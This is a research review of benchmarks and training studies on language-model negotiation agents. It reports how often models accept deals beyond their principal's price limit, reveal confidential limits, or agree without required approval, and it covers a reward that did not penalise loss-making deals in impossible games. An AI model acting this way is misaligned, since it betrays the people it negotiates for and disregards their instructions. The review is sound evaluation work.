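Another problem is that the saboteur's stated minimum does not show which deals it should accept. The saboteur receives more than 100 points if there is no deal, so any deal that passes is worse for it than no deal. The same is true for the losing player in strictly competitive Deal or No Deal.

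The first reproduction, *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025), reports the missing rates. It covers ten games per incentive with each of two newer models. The counts below assume 26 proposals per game, which fits the published percentages.

| Wrong deals, out of about 260 proposals | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
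| All compromising | 7 (2.7%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Greedy | 7 (2.7%) | 6 (2.3%) |
| Sabotage, no assigned target | 0 | 0 |
| Sabotage, assigned target | 2 (0.8%) | 0 |

Greed left GPT-4o mini's rate of wrong deals unchanged and may have raised Qwen's, but all six of Qwen's wrong deals could come from one or two games. Together, the two models made 8 wrong deals in about 520 proposals when everyone compromised and 2 in about 1,040 under sabotage. This difference would be unlikely to arise by chance if proposals were independent, but parties often repeat one another's deals.

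The Green Alliance's scores suggest a reason for the surprising fall under sabotage. In the original software, the environmental party is also the saboteur. If García and colleagues kept that setting, the saboteur was the party most easily drawn into a wrong deal by compromising, and it stopped compromising. Sabotage would then have removed one source of wrong deals without making any party more careful.

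The prompt mattered more than any of these incentives. With one version of the prompt, GPT-4o mini made wrong deals in 1.9% of its proposals when everyone compromised. Leaving out only the step that told it to calculate its score for earlier deals raised the rate to 11.2%. In the original study, GPT-4's rate was about the same with this step (1.5%) and without it (1.4%), probably because it could do the sums unprompted.

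### What the reproductions could not confirm

García and colleagues could not reproduce the exact results, because the original software didn't fix the random order in which the parties spoke. More seriously, they dispute that the game measures communication and negotiation. In one setup, six copies of GPT-4o mini found an acceptable deal in 8 of 10 games. A single copy playing Eventix did so in 8 or 9 without hearing from the other parties, because it could guess from the project description what they wanted. But with the longer prompt they used to compare incentives, the lone copy succeeded in only 3 games and the group in 7, so this finding also depends on the prompt. Where the lone copy does as well as the group, a greedy party's arguments have little effect on the final deal because Eventix hardly uses them.

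For the second reproduction, Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, tested 14 models in the compromising game. They found wrong-deal rates from 0.2% for a Llama 70B model trained to reason to 23.6% for a compressed version of Mixtral. GPT-4o's rate was 0.6%. They could not confirm that the benchmark allows objective comparisons between models, because the hardest game for one model was often easier for another. They also did not find good evidence that its games are diverse.

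They do consider the claim about greed and sabotage confirmed, because parties' scores shifted in the expected direction. But the success rates, from 20 games per cell for the two newer models, don't all follow the original pattern.

| Games with a successful final deal | GPT-4, original study | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All compromising | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| Environmental party greedy | 57% | 80% | 95% |
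| Leading party greedy | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Two other parties greedy | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| All greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| Sabotage, no assigned target | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Sabotage, assigned target | 58% | 70% | 85% |

GPT-4o mini reached more deals with a saboteur present than without one. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that a single greedy party may have led the others to concede earlier, which might also apply to sabotage. The result for greed conflicts with the first reproduction, in which GPT-4o mini succeeded in 7 of 10 compromising games and none of the greedy ones. The two teams used different prompts and may have made different parties greedy.

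Both teams also found errors in the software. One error lowered Eventix's minimum by 10 points in every game when judging success, although according to the prompt, the bonus applied only to unanimous agreements. Another sent a model's entire output, including its private reasoning, to the other parties when the model left out the tags around its public answer. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues traced most of the apparent leaks of confidential information in their runs to this second error. García and colleagues found such formatting failures in 39% to 67% of outputs from four small models and in almost none from larger ones. The original measure could count these failures as poor secrecy, whereas under Hakimov and colleagues' rules for Deal or No Deal, a format error would have ended the game.

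All of these studies provide less evidence about the models most likely to break rules. Davidson and colleagues excluded the LLaMA 2 models after they failed to reach an agreement in any of ten qualifying games, and Abdelnabi and colleagues left out two small models that couldn't follow the format. Excluding them is reasonable when testing bargaining skill, but it removes the models whose error rates could have changed the most with the incentive.

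A better test of incentives in the six-party game would need more games and a separate count of wrong deals for each party. If proposals were independent, detecting a doubling of GPT-4o mini's wrong-deal rate from 2.7% would take about 830 proposals per incentive, or 32 games instead of ten. It would take more if errors cluster. The separate counts, which could come from existing transcripts, would show whether greedy parties make fewer wrong deals while their partners make more, and whether the Green Alliance made most of the wrong deals in the compromising games.

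## Price bargaining in 2026: offers beyond an agent's own limit

In price bargaining, the main rule is often the agent's own limit. Suppose a buyer's prompt says never to pay more than $1,000 for a machine, and the seller has a private minimum of $800. After several rounds, the seller asks for $1,050 and the buyer accepts. The reply is correctly formatted and timed, and the price is within the range the game allows, so the program records a deal. But the buyer has broken its instruction and is $50 worse off than if it had walked away.

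In price bargaining games, the buyer usually scores its limit minus the price, the seller scores the price minus its own limit, and both score zero without a deal. If the buyer's limit is $1,000 and the seller's is $800, any price between the two is better for both players than no deal, but every dollar one player gains comes from the other. If the seller's limit were $1,100, no price would suit both, and the right result would be no deal.

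In a cooperative version where each player received the sum of the two scores, any price p would give both players (1,000 − p) + (p − 800) = 200 points. A buyer that cared only about points could accept $1,050 without losing any, while a buyer that followed its instructions would still refuse. When players keep their own scores, both kinds of buyer should refuse, so compliance doesn't show which kind a model is. None of the 2026 studies covered here ran a joint-score version. They measure how often models break rules when interests are opposed, but they don't show that opposed interests cause the violations.

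The studies also treat the $1,050 purchase differently. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, in which a model bargains over a single price with a scripted opponent. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) presents SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which the model bargains for a person who has given it instructions. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) reports a tournament in a simulated freight market, where the program enforces the limits itself.

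| What the model does | Zhang and colleagues | Liu | De Avila-Armenta and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts a price beyond its limit | Deal stands; critical violation | Deal stands; breach of loyalty | Illegal; up to two retries, then forfeit |
| Makes a less generous offer than its last one | Secondary violation | Not counted | Illegal; up to two retries, then forfeit |
| Sends a reply the program can't read | Secondary violation, or critical if it contains no usable action | One retry; two failures in a row end the game | Up to two retries, then forfeit |

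### How often models broke their limit

In TERMS-Bench, the opponent is a program with a hidden limit, level of urgency and temperament. The program chooses its moves and a language model only puts them into words, so every tested model faces the same opponent. Each tested model played 1,800 games, including 600 in which no price suited both sides.

Zhang and colleagues count a critical violation when a model names a price outside the public range, offers or accepts a price beyond its own limit, or takes an invalid action. Invalid actions include accepting before the opponent has named a price and making an offer without a price. The main violation rate is the share of games with at least one critical violation, so it combines ordinary rule errors with breaches of a model's own limit, which the program allows.

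The headline critical rate excludes secondary violations, so a model with a rate of zero may still have broken some rules. The main secondary violation is an offer that moves backwards, as when a buyer offers $900 and then $850. The game's rules forbid this, but Zhang and colleagues consider it less serious than a loss-making offer and treat it as a sign of incoherent bargaining. Another is acting after the last permitted turn, though the software normally prevents it.

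In the next table, the share of the gain is the fraction of the distance between the two limits that the model captured in an average deal. In the example, a buyer who pays $850 has a share of 0.75. The violation counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Deals where one was possible | Share of the gain per deal | Games with a critical violation, out of 1,800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
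| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.52 | 1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.8% | 0.64 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.64 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.54 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.61 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.61 | 27 (1.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 0.61 | 37 (2.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 0.63 | 11 (0.6%) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 97.1% | 0.61 | 0 |
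| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.72 | 24 (1.3%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.36 | 0 |
| Simple program, fixed concessions of 30% | 99.9% | 0.39 | 0 |

Critical violations were rare, at 101 in 23,400 games, and four models committed 99 of them. They were almost unrelated to the deal rate (rank correlation about −0.1). GPT-4o-mini missed nearly half of the possible deals but had no critical violations, while Qwen3.6-Plus closed 98% of possible deals and had the most violations. Misjudging the opponent does not explain the violations either, since Grok 4.20 inferred the opponent's hidden traits most accurately and still had 27 games with a violation.

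Because these rates are so low, comparing them with rates in a cooperative version would require many games, but it would still be feasible. Detecting a doubling of GLM-5.1's 1.3% rate would take about 1,700 games per version, slightly fewer than each model already played.

Models may find it harder to keep a limit they have to calculate themselves. Zhang and colleagues also ran a commercial version in which profit depended on the resale value, several costs and the number of units. They reported a 32.6% rate of loss-making deals for GPT-4o-mini in this version, although the model had no critical violations in the main test. Arithmetic caused similar trouble in the six-party game, where parties proposed deals below their own minimum scores.

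Breaches of the limit were more common in Liu's benchmark, which covers 17 open-weight models of up to 120 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 1% and 26% of games ended in an agreement beyond the model's own limit. The average across models was about 5% of games, or roughly 8% of agreements. The two smallest models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, account for nearly half of these breaches.

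Gemma-4-31B, the only model in both benchmarks, had a critical violation in 1 of 1,800 games in TERMS-Bench and broke its limit in about 1% of Liu's games. Zhang and colleagues ran models at the highest reasoning setting available, whereas Liu switched reasoning off or set it low. Liu's instructions are also longer and can change during the game, so the difference may not come from reasoning alone.

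In 30% of Liu's situations, the person tightens the limit at the third turn. Of the agreements that models reached after such a change, 15% were beyond the new limit, and most of these (13% of the agreements) were still within the old one. The models seem to have lost track of the new instruction and kept using the old limit, rather than being willing to accept any price.

### Agreements within the limit that still broke instructions

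In Liu's games, the agent must follow other rules besides a price limit. In one game, it has ten turns to negotiate down a $5,450 hospital bill for a man called Ethan. The agent may agree to $2,650 or less on its own. Between $2,650 and $3,600 it must ask Ethan first, and it must never agree to more than $3,600. It must also ask before sharing his pay stubs and may not mention his inheritance.

An agreement at $3,000 is therefore well within Ethan's limit but still a breach if the agent hasn't asked him. Liu takes the standards from the law on agents who act for others. The agent must not accept terms worse than the person's limit (loyalty), must ask first where the instructions say so (obedience to authority), and must not reveal the limit, sensitive facts or bargaining weaknesses (confidentiality). A game counts as a *faithful success* if it has the correct outcome and the agent breaches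 none of these duties. In 10% of scenarios, the correct outcome is no agreement.

Faithful success ranged from 6% for Nemotron-3.5-30B and Qwen3.5-2B to 75% for Gemma-4-26B. A simple rule-based agent reached 92% on the same 1,435 test scenarios. It shared useful evidence, revealed nothing private, asked for a supervisor when the other side called an offer final, and asked for approval before accepting anything in the middle band. Liu wrote it knowing some of how the software generated the scenarios, such as the words that appear in the titles of sensitive documents, so 92% is an upper reference and not a fair comparison with the models. Still, it shows that an agent can nearly always follow the instructions and get the right outcome.

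Of the 13,755 agreements the 17 models reached, 48% involved at least one breach. The share was 18% for Gemma-4-26B and 96% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. The rates over all games show that most breaches did not involve paying or accepting too much.

| Breach | Average over the 17 models | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Told the other side the limit | 34% of games | 2–80% |
| Revealed a sensitive fact or document | 15% | 3–33% |
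| Agreed, or shared a protected document, without required approval | 12% | 2–23% |
| Agreed to terms beyond the limit | 5% | 1–26% |
| Revealed a weakness, such as a deadline | 3% | 0–13% |

(The averages are calculated from rounded figures, and some scenarios include deliberate attempts to draw out private information.)

With 16 of the 17 models, the agent revealed its limit to the other side more often than it broke that limit. The exception was Qwen3.5-0.8B, which revealed its limit in 2% of games and broke it in 26%.

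Revealing the limit to the other side lowers the agent's gain in this benchmark because the scripted opponent then offers exactly that amount and stops conceding. Adding one sentence stating the limit reduced the rule-based agent's average gain from 0.70 to zero, on a scale where 1 is the best result a faithful agent could get. Liu notes that real language models often fail to exploit a known limit, so this is close to a worst case. Against a less exploitative opponent, the agent would still breach the person's confidence, but the person might lose nothing.

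Liu varied the opponent's tactics while keeping the agent's instructions identical. When the opponent opened with a more extreme offer and conceded more slowly, the share of games with a breach rose by 6 percentage points compared with a control condition. Inventing a deadline or a legal cap on the payment, without changing the concessions, had almost no effect on breaches. A tougher opponent can therefore make breaches more likely even when the two sides' interests stay the same. Liu calls the control condition "cooperative" to describe the opponent's friendlier manner, but the agent still bargains for its own side, so the study doesn't compare joint and separate scores.

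Neither better prompts nor a software check solved the problem for Qwen3.5-9B, the one model on which Liu tried them. A checklist of duties left faithful success at 30%. A longer set of loyalty instructions reduced breaches, but agreements fell from 59% to 26% of games and faithful success to 23%. A program that blocked unauthorized agreements eliminated breaches of the price limit and cut breaches of authority from 12% to 2%. Faithful success rose only to 33%, an increase that could be chance, because the program didn't read the agent's messages and so couldn't stop it from giving away secrets. (Training might change these habits too, but Liu did not test that.)

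### What a high deal rate hides

Liu's naive agent accepts the first offer, so it reaches a deal in every scenario. However, it goes beyond the person's limit in 99% of them and never achieves a faithful success. The careful rule-based agent makes deals in only 82% of scenarios, partly because some have no acceptable deal.

Across the 17 language models, the deal rate closely tracked faithful success (rank correlation 0.90). Some of this correlation follows from the definition. In nine out of ten scenarios an acceptable deal exists, and an agent that misses it can't have a faithful success, however well it behaves. Weak models also tend both to miss deals and to break instructions. The deal rate can therefore rank models roughly correctly without showing whether a given deal is sound. Granite-4.2-30B made deals in 70% of games and Gemma-4-E4B in 68%, but their faithful success rates were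 40% and 54%.

Checking the final price as well doesn't expose every breach, because in 29% of the agreements with a breach, that price was better than the person's limit.

TERMS-Bench shows that the final score can also fail to reveal a breach when there is no deal. Suppose the buyer's limit is $900 and the seller's is $1,000. The buyer breaks its limit by offering $950, but the seller refuses because the offer is below the seller's limit. The buyer scores zero, the same as if it had recognized that no deal was possible and left, so the breach can be detected only by checking each offer.

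Zhang and colleagues found that GLM-5.1 breached its own limit in games where no price suited both sides. It reached no agreement in any of those 600 games, so its false-agreement rate was zero. Among all 13 models, only Qwen3.6-Plus made such an agreement, and only once. The opponent's limit had kept the models' offers from becoming agreements. Because a zero rate doesn't show that a model kept to its own limit, Zhang and colleagues also record how often a model ends an impossible negotiation itself, rather than waiting for the opponent to leave or the rounds to run out.

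Even an agent with little bargaining skill can have a deal rate near 100%. The simple program in the table, which moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer, closes 99.9% of possible deals without a violation. It gets 39% of the available gain, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 gets 70% with a slightly lower deal rate.

### Limits that the program enforces

In the freight tournament, an agent can't close a deal beyond its limit because the program rejects the move. Carriers sell transport and shippers buy it, with six turns each to agree on a price. If the reference price of a route is $2,000, a carrier may offer between $1,850 and $2,150 and can never raise its price from one turn to the next. A shipper may not offer more than its sale price minus the cost of its goods, and can never lower its offer. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues mainly compared nine conventional negotiating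 programs under these rules, but also entered nine language models in a smaller market, most of them from 2024 and old by 2026 standards.

A language model that gives an invalid answer tries again, and it forfeits after three failed attempts. The next table gives the share of requests that each model answered in the required structure on its first try, and the share of its 40 simulated days in each role that ended with a trading partner.

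| Model | First try correct: carrier | First try correct: shipper | Found a partner: carrier | Found a partner: shipper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32% | 26% | 38% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 58% | 80% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 49% | 52% | 90% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 81% | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55% | 88% | 97% | 100% |
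| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 98% | 82% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 25% | 26% | 3% | 3% |

DeepSeek-R1 1.5B got the structure wrong on about half of its first tries but found a partner on at least nine days out of ten. Retries can hide such errors, as they did in Liao and colleagues' version of Deal or No Deal. Each model also negotiated with four possible partners at once, so it still had three others if one negotiation failed.

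The 70B version of DeepSeek-R1 did badly for a different reason. Its answers took about 92 seconds on average on the researchers' single graphics card, just over the 90-second limit. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute the model's results to this setup, so the results are not good evidence of how well it follows a format.

Seven of the nine models did better as shippers than as carriers, some by a wide margin. The reason is unclear. If the count includes illegal prices as well as malformed answers, the carrier's narrow price range could explain the difference, since a shipper has only an upper limit. The comparison is also less reliable for the DeepSeek models, because the researchers asked them to skip their reasoning only in the shipper games.

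Finding a partner was a poor sign of success for carriers. Three language models found one every day, and all three lost money, averaging $21 to $136 a day below the reference price. Shippers choose the cheapest carrier available, so they tend to pick agents that give in easily. Qwen2.5 7B lost an average of $136, close to the maximum of about $143 that the rules allow on a typical route. Llama 3.3 70B found a partner on only 82% of days, but it was the only language model with a positive average as a carrier.

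Forfeits distorted the scores in the other direction. A carrier without a partner scores zero, while the tournament's weakest conventional program lost about $61 a day in these markets. As a carrier, DeepSeek-R1 70B therefore beat that program by a statistically significant margin, although it completed a deal on only one day in 40.

In one recorded negotiation, DeepSeek-R1 7B, playing a shipper, tried to accept at its fourth turn when no offer was within its limit. The program enforced the limit by refusing, and the model made a legal offer instead. In TERMS-Bench, accepting a price beyond the limit would have closed a loss-making deal. At its next turn, the model tried to accept again but included a price of $3,022.19, which the format allows only for offers. It sent the same answer three times and forfeited the negotiation.

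## Training models to trade under private information

Training can either lower or raise the rate at which a model breaks its own price limit. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained two small models with a reward that was the same for a loss-making deal as for no deal. The smaller model nearly stopped selling at a loss after imitating a stronger model, but resumed after reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, penalized every offer above a buyer's budget, and such offers almost disappeared. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to the penalty alone.

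### Binding offers and free text

Bergemann and colleagues built a game in which a buyer with a private maximum and a seller with a private minimum have ten rounds to agree on the price of one item, such as a used laptop. The models act by calling functions to make an offer, accept or reject one, send a message, look up past prices, or end the negotiation.

Only offers are binding. If a seller with a minimum of $900 writes in a message that it could accept $800, that doesn't commit it to a sale. If it makes a formal offer of $800 and the buyer accepts, the program compares the price with the minimum and records a violation. This check doesn't require interpreting the conversation, which Liao and colleagues used GPT-4 to do. However, it misses offers that violate a player's limit but are refused by the other side. TERMS-Bench counts these.

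The prompt forbids any deal at a loss and tells the model to calculate its profit before making or accepting an offer. About a third of the scenarios are impossible games, in which any price would cause a loss for at least one player, so any deal breaks the rule.

### Most losses came from selling to o3

Before training any model, Bergemann and colleagues ran a 15,000-game tournament among five models from 2025. Each model played both roles against all five, including a copy of itself. When a deal was possible, no model made a loss-making deal in more than 0.7% of its games in either role. The next table covers the games where no deal was possible, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

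| Loss-making deals in impossible games | As buyer (1,000 games) | As seller, to o3 (200 games) | As seller, to the other buyers (800 games) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| o3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sellers made 55 loss-making deals and buyers made 8. This difference is mostly an effect of one buyer, o3, rather than the systematic difficulty with the seller role that the paper infers. Of the sellers' 55 deals, 50 were sales to o3, and DeepSeek-V3 made the other five. In games where a deal was possible, sellers and buyers had about the same number of violations, 19 and 21 in 10,000 games.

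o3 almost always stayed within its own limit, so the seller absorbed the whole gap. If the buyer can pay at most $850 and the seller needs $1,100, a sale within the buyer's limit costs the seller at least $250.

It's less clear how o3 brought this about. Bergemann and colleagues point to its aggressive opening offers, but these stood out only when o3 was selling. It then opened at about three times its minimum, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. As a buyer, o3 opened 39% below the asking price. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened 40% below, yet no seller made a loss-making deal with it in an impossible game. o3 conceded more slowly than any other buyer, which may have worn sellers down. These figures on bargaining style come from games where a deal was possible. o3's messages may matter more, and the transcripts could show whether they do.

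GPT-4.1 had the same kind of instructions and the same payoffs against every buyer, but it sold at a loss in 23 of 200 games against o3 and in none of 800 against the other buyers.

o3 was also the most profitable model. It captured 47% of the available gain per deal as a buyer and 77% as a seller, and it closed more of the possible deals than any other model in either role.

### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

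Bergemann and colleagues then trained the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 in two stages:

1. Copies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, negotiated with each other in the simulator. The researchers filtered these games and split them into turns. Qwen3 learned to write each turn from the ones before it.
2. The resulting model played against GPT-4.1, as buyer or seller at random. It negotiated each scenario eight times, and training made its behaviour in the games with above-average rewards more likely.

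Imitation doesn't involve any payoff, since the model simply copies what DeepSeek-R1 wrote. In the second stage, the reward is

R = 0.5 × (readable function calls) + 0.5 × (calls that run) + 0.5 × (consistent offers) + (share of the gain).

Each term lies between 0 and 1. The first two score the format. The third checks that the model doesn't accept a worse deal than one it has already rejected, or propose terms worse than those the opponent has rejected. The paper calls this term "constraints", but the term doesn't check whether the model stays within its price limit. The last term is zero if there is no deal or if the model makes a deal at a loss.

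Suppose the trained model is the seller and makes no errors in its format or offers. In the possible game, its minimum is $900 and the buyer's maximum is $1,200. In the impossible game, its minimum is $1,100 and the buyer's maximum is $850.

| Outcome for the seller | Reward, possible game | Reward, impossible game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sells at $1,050 | 2.0 | – |
| Walks away | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sells at $800 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

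Selling at a loss forfeits the half point for a good deal in the possible game but does not reduce the reward in the impossible game. There, if all eight attempts are flawless in form, they earn the same reward whether the model sells or leaves, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. The paper's formal definition of the game, however, assigns a loss-making deal a value of minus infinity.

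### What each stage changed

The researchers tested each version in each role against GPT-4.1, in 400 games where a deal was possible and 400 where it was not. They ran the same number of games against o3-mini, which none of the models had played against in training. Each cell below gives the result against GPT-4.1 first, then the result against o3-mini. Deal rates and shares of the gain cover only games where a deal was possible.

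| Model and stage | Loss-making deals, impossible games | Loss-making deals, possible games | Deal rate | Share of the gain per deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B seller, untrained | 4.0% / 4.0% | 3.75% / 1.0% | 80% / 70% | 33% / 25% |
| 8B seller, imitation | 0.5% / 0.25% | 0.25% / 0.5% | 70% / 57% | 61% / 65% |
| 8B seller, both stages | 4.0% / 6.5% | 3.25% / 2.5% | 78% / 69% | 32% / 26% |
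| 14B seller, untrained | 0% / 0.25% | 1.0% / 0.25% | 97% / 95% | 39% / 33% |
| 14B seller, imitation | 0.25% / 0.25% | 0% / 0.5% | 49% / 41% | 58% / 61% |
| 14B seller, both stages | 0.25% / 0% | 1.25% / 0.25% | 99% / 96% | 40% / 38% |
| 8B buyer, untrained | 0% / 0.25% | 0.5% / 1.0% | 70% / 67% | 22% / 11% |
| 8B buyer, imitation | 0.25% / 0.25% | 0% / 1.25% | 86% / 79% | 41% / 36% |
| 8B buyer, both stages | 0% / 0% | 0.25% / 0.75% | 70% / 70% | 20% / 12% |
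| 14B buyer, untrained | not reported | 0.25% / 0.25% | 97% / 95% | 23% / 13% |
| 14B buyer, imitation | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1.0% | 72% / 64% | 45% / 37% |
| 14B buyer, both stages | 0.5% / 0% | 0.25% / 0.25% | 96% / 94% | 22% / 13% |

(The paper's text gives lower deal rates for the untrained 8B buyer, 53.5% and 57.0%, but the improvements it reports match the figures above.)

Only the 8B seller broke its limit often enough for training to make a visible difference. Against GPT-4.1, its loss-making deals in impossible games fell from 16 to 2 after imitation and returned to 16 after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, they fell from 16 to 1, then rose to 26. The fall and the rebound are too large to be due to chance. The paper also suggests that a new opponent made the final model worse than the untrained one, but the difference between 26 and 16 in 400 games is only about 1.6 standard errors.

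Imitation made the models hold out for better prices. They captured far more of the gain from each deal, and all but the 8B buyer closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning reversed nearly all of these changes. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which only closing a deal could raise. They think this pushed the models to make deals, even at a loss.

That explanation fits the 14B seller but not the other three cases. Multiplying the deal rate by the share of the gain gives the average value of the reward's profit term in possible games.

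| Average share of the gain per game, against GPT-4.1 | Untrained | After imitation | After both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B buyer | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 8B seller | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 14B buyer | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 14B seller | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

In the first three rows, reinforcement learning lowered the model's profit against the opponent it trained with, although the reward was supposed to increase it. The 8B buyer also closed fewer deals. A preference for any deal over none can't explain the drop in profit, because the fewer or better deals of the imitation stage were already worth more. Improvements in format and consistency could have offset the lost profit in the total reward, but the results don't report those terms separately.

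Another oddity is that the final models ended up so close to the untrained ones on almost every measure. According to the paper's appendix, the model began the second stage by learning to write valid function calls, which imitation should already have taught it. Violations then fell from over 30% to under 5%, although no version had a violation rate above 6.5% in the tests. The appendix may count violations differently, but a technical fault, such as starting the second stage from the wrong copy of the model, could also produce results like these. Such a fault would be worth ruling out before drawing lessons about reward design from the 8B seller's rebound.

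### A direct penalty for going over budget

Bergemann and colleagues recommend an explicit penalty for loss-making deals. Liu and colleagues used one when they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer of products from Amazon listings, against a seller run by the same model. The program intercepted any seller reply with a price below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from the seller's mistakes.

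The buyer's reward for a good deal is its share of the gain, and its reward for walking away is 0. If the buyer proposes a price above its budget or makes a format error, the game ends at once with a reward of −1. Any deal in an impossible game, where the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget, also earns −1. The seller never goes below its cost, so the buyer loses at least the gap between cost and budget, and the reward can't fall below −1.

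The budget measure covers offers as well as completed deals. The first column below shows results with a seller that had no special instructions. In the next three columns, the seller had instructions to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost every offer. In the last column, GPT-5.4 with reasoning replaced the usual seller.

| Offers above budget | Neutral | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding | GPT-5.4 as seller |
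| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 10.4% | 7.8% | 19.0% | 36.7% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.6% | 10.2% | 36.9% | 52.0% | not reported |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The buyer trained only with the neutral seller, so the low rates in the other columns are good evidence that the habit carried over. With the neutral seller, the buyer's deal rate also rose from 73% to 92%, and its share of the gain per deal rose from 24% to 84%.

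The buyer learned to stay within its budget much sooner than it learned to bargain. Offers above budget fell to almost zero within the first few of 60 training rounds. Between rounds 12 and 20, the buyer offered prices so low that sellers often walked away, but it still didn't go over budget to close a deal.

The violation rates of the untrained Qwen3 and Llama more than tripled when the seller refused to concede, but fell slightly when it begged. In SovereignNegotiation-Bench, too, slower concessions increased breaches, while invented deadlines hardly did. Going over budget didn't help the untrained buyers. In games against the unyielding seller, Llama offered more than its budget over half the time but reached a deal only 0.2% of the time.

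Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, used a similar penalty to train a seller that negotiates with several buyers at once. The seller receives a negative reward when it offers or accepts a price below its cost. The 8B seller trained with Bergemann and colleagues' reward never received such a penalty.

However, the two price-bargaining experiments don't isolate the effect of a penalty. Liu and colleagues trained a larger model than Bergemann and colleagues did, only as a buyer, and without a separate imitation stage. In Bergemann and colleagues' study, buyers committed few violations to begin with. A fair comparison would require training the same model against the same opponent, once with the penalty and once without.

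### Whether the models learned the limit

The reward used by Bergemann and colleagues incidentally makes it possible to test whether a model learns the rule or only the payoff. Selling at a loss lowers the model's reward in possible games, where it could have made a profitable deal, but not in impossible games. If reinforcement learning reduced violations only in possible games, the model would seem to have learned the payoff. A reduction in both would be better explained by the model having learned the rule.

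The 8B seller's violations, measured after each stage, fell in both kinds of game after imitation and rose in both during reinforcement learning. The rise fits neither explanation. Imitation involved no payoff, so the model didn't need to lose reward to stop making loss-making deals. It may still not have learned the rule, because DeepSeek-R1's games also taught it to ask for higher prices, and a seller that holds out for a large profit will rarely get down to its minimum.

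The same doubt applies to the penalized buyer. In one example, a bottle of cologne was listed at $70 and the buyer's budget was $56. The untrained buyer opened at $50, described a $60 offer in its private reasoning as "still within my budget ($56)", and eventually paid $56. The trained buyer opened at $10 and paid $30. A buyer that starts so low is unlikely to reach its limit in six turns. Its results with the unyielding seller are more convincing, since it rarely went over budget even when most games ended without a deal. But every violation reduced its reward in training, so Liu and colleagues' experiment can't show whether it would follow a limit if there were no penalty for breaking it.

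The joint-score version of price bargaining could test this without retraining, because a player in that version loses no points when the price goes beyond their limit. The prompt would still have to state the limit.

Tabacof and Joglekar found a formatting error that lowered their sellers' scores little or not at all. The sellers had no minimum price to violate, because the reward made even the worst contract better than no deal. Each turn was supposed to consist of ordinary prose followed by a machine-readable action. When the smallest seller was trained at the highest learning rate, 91.6% of its turns leaked part of the action into the prose that the buyer read, yet it scored 0.05 higher than its untrained version. The format penalty did not target such leaks.
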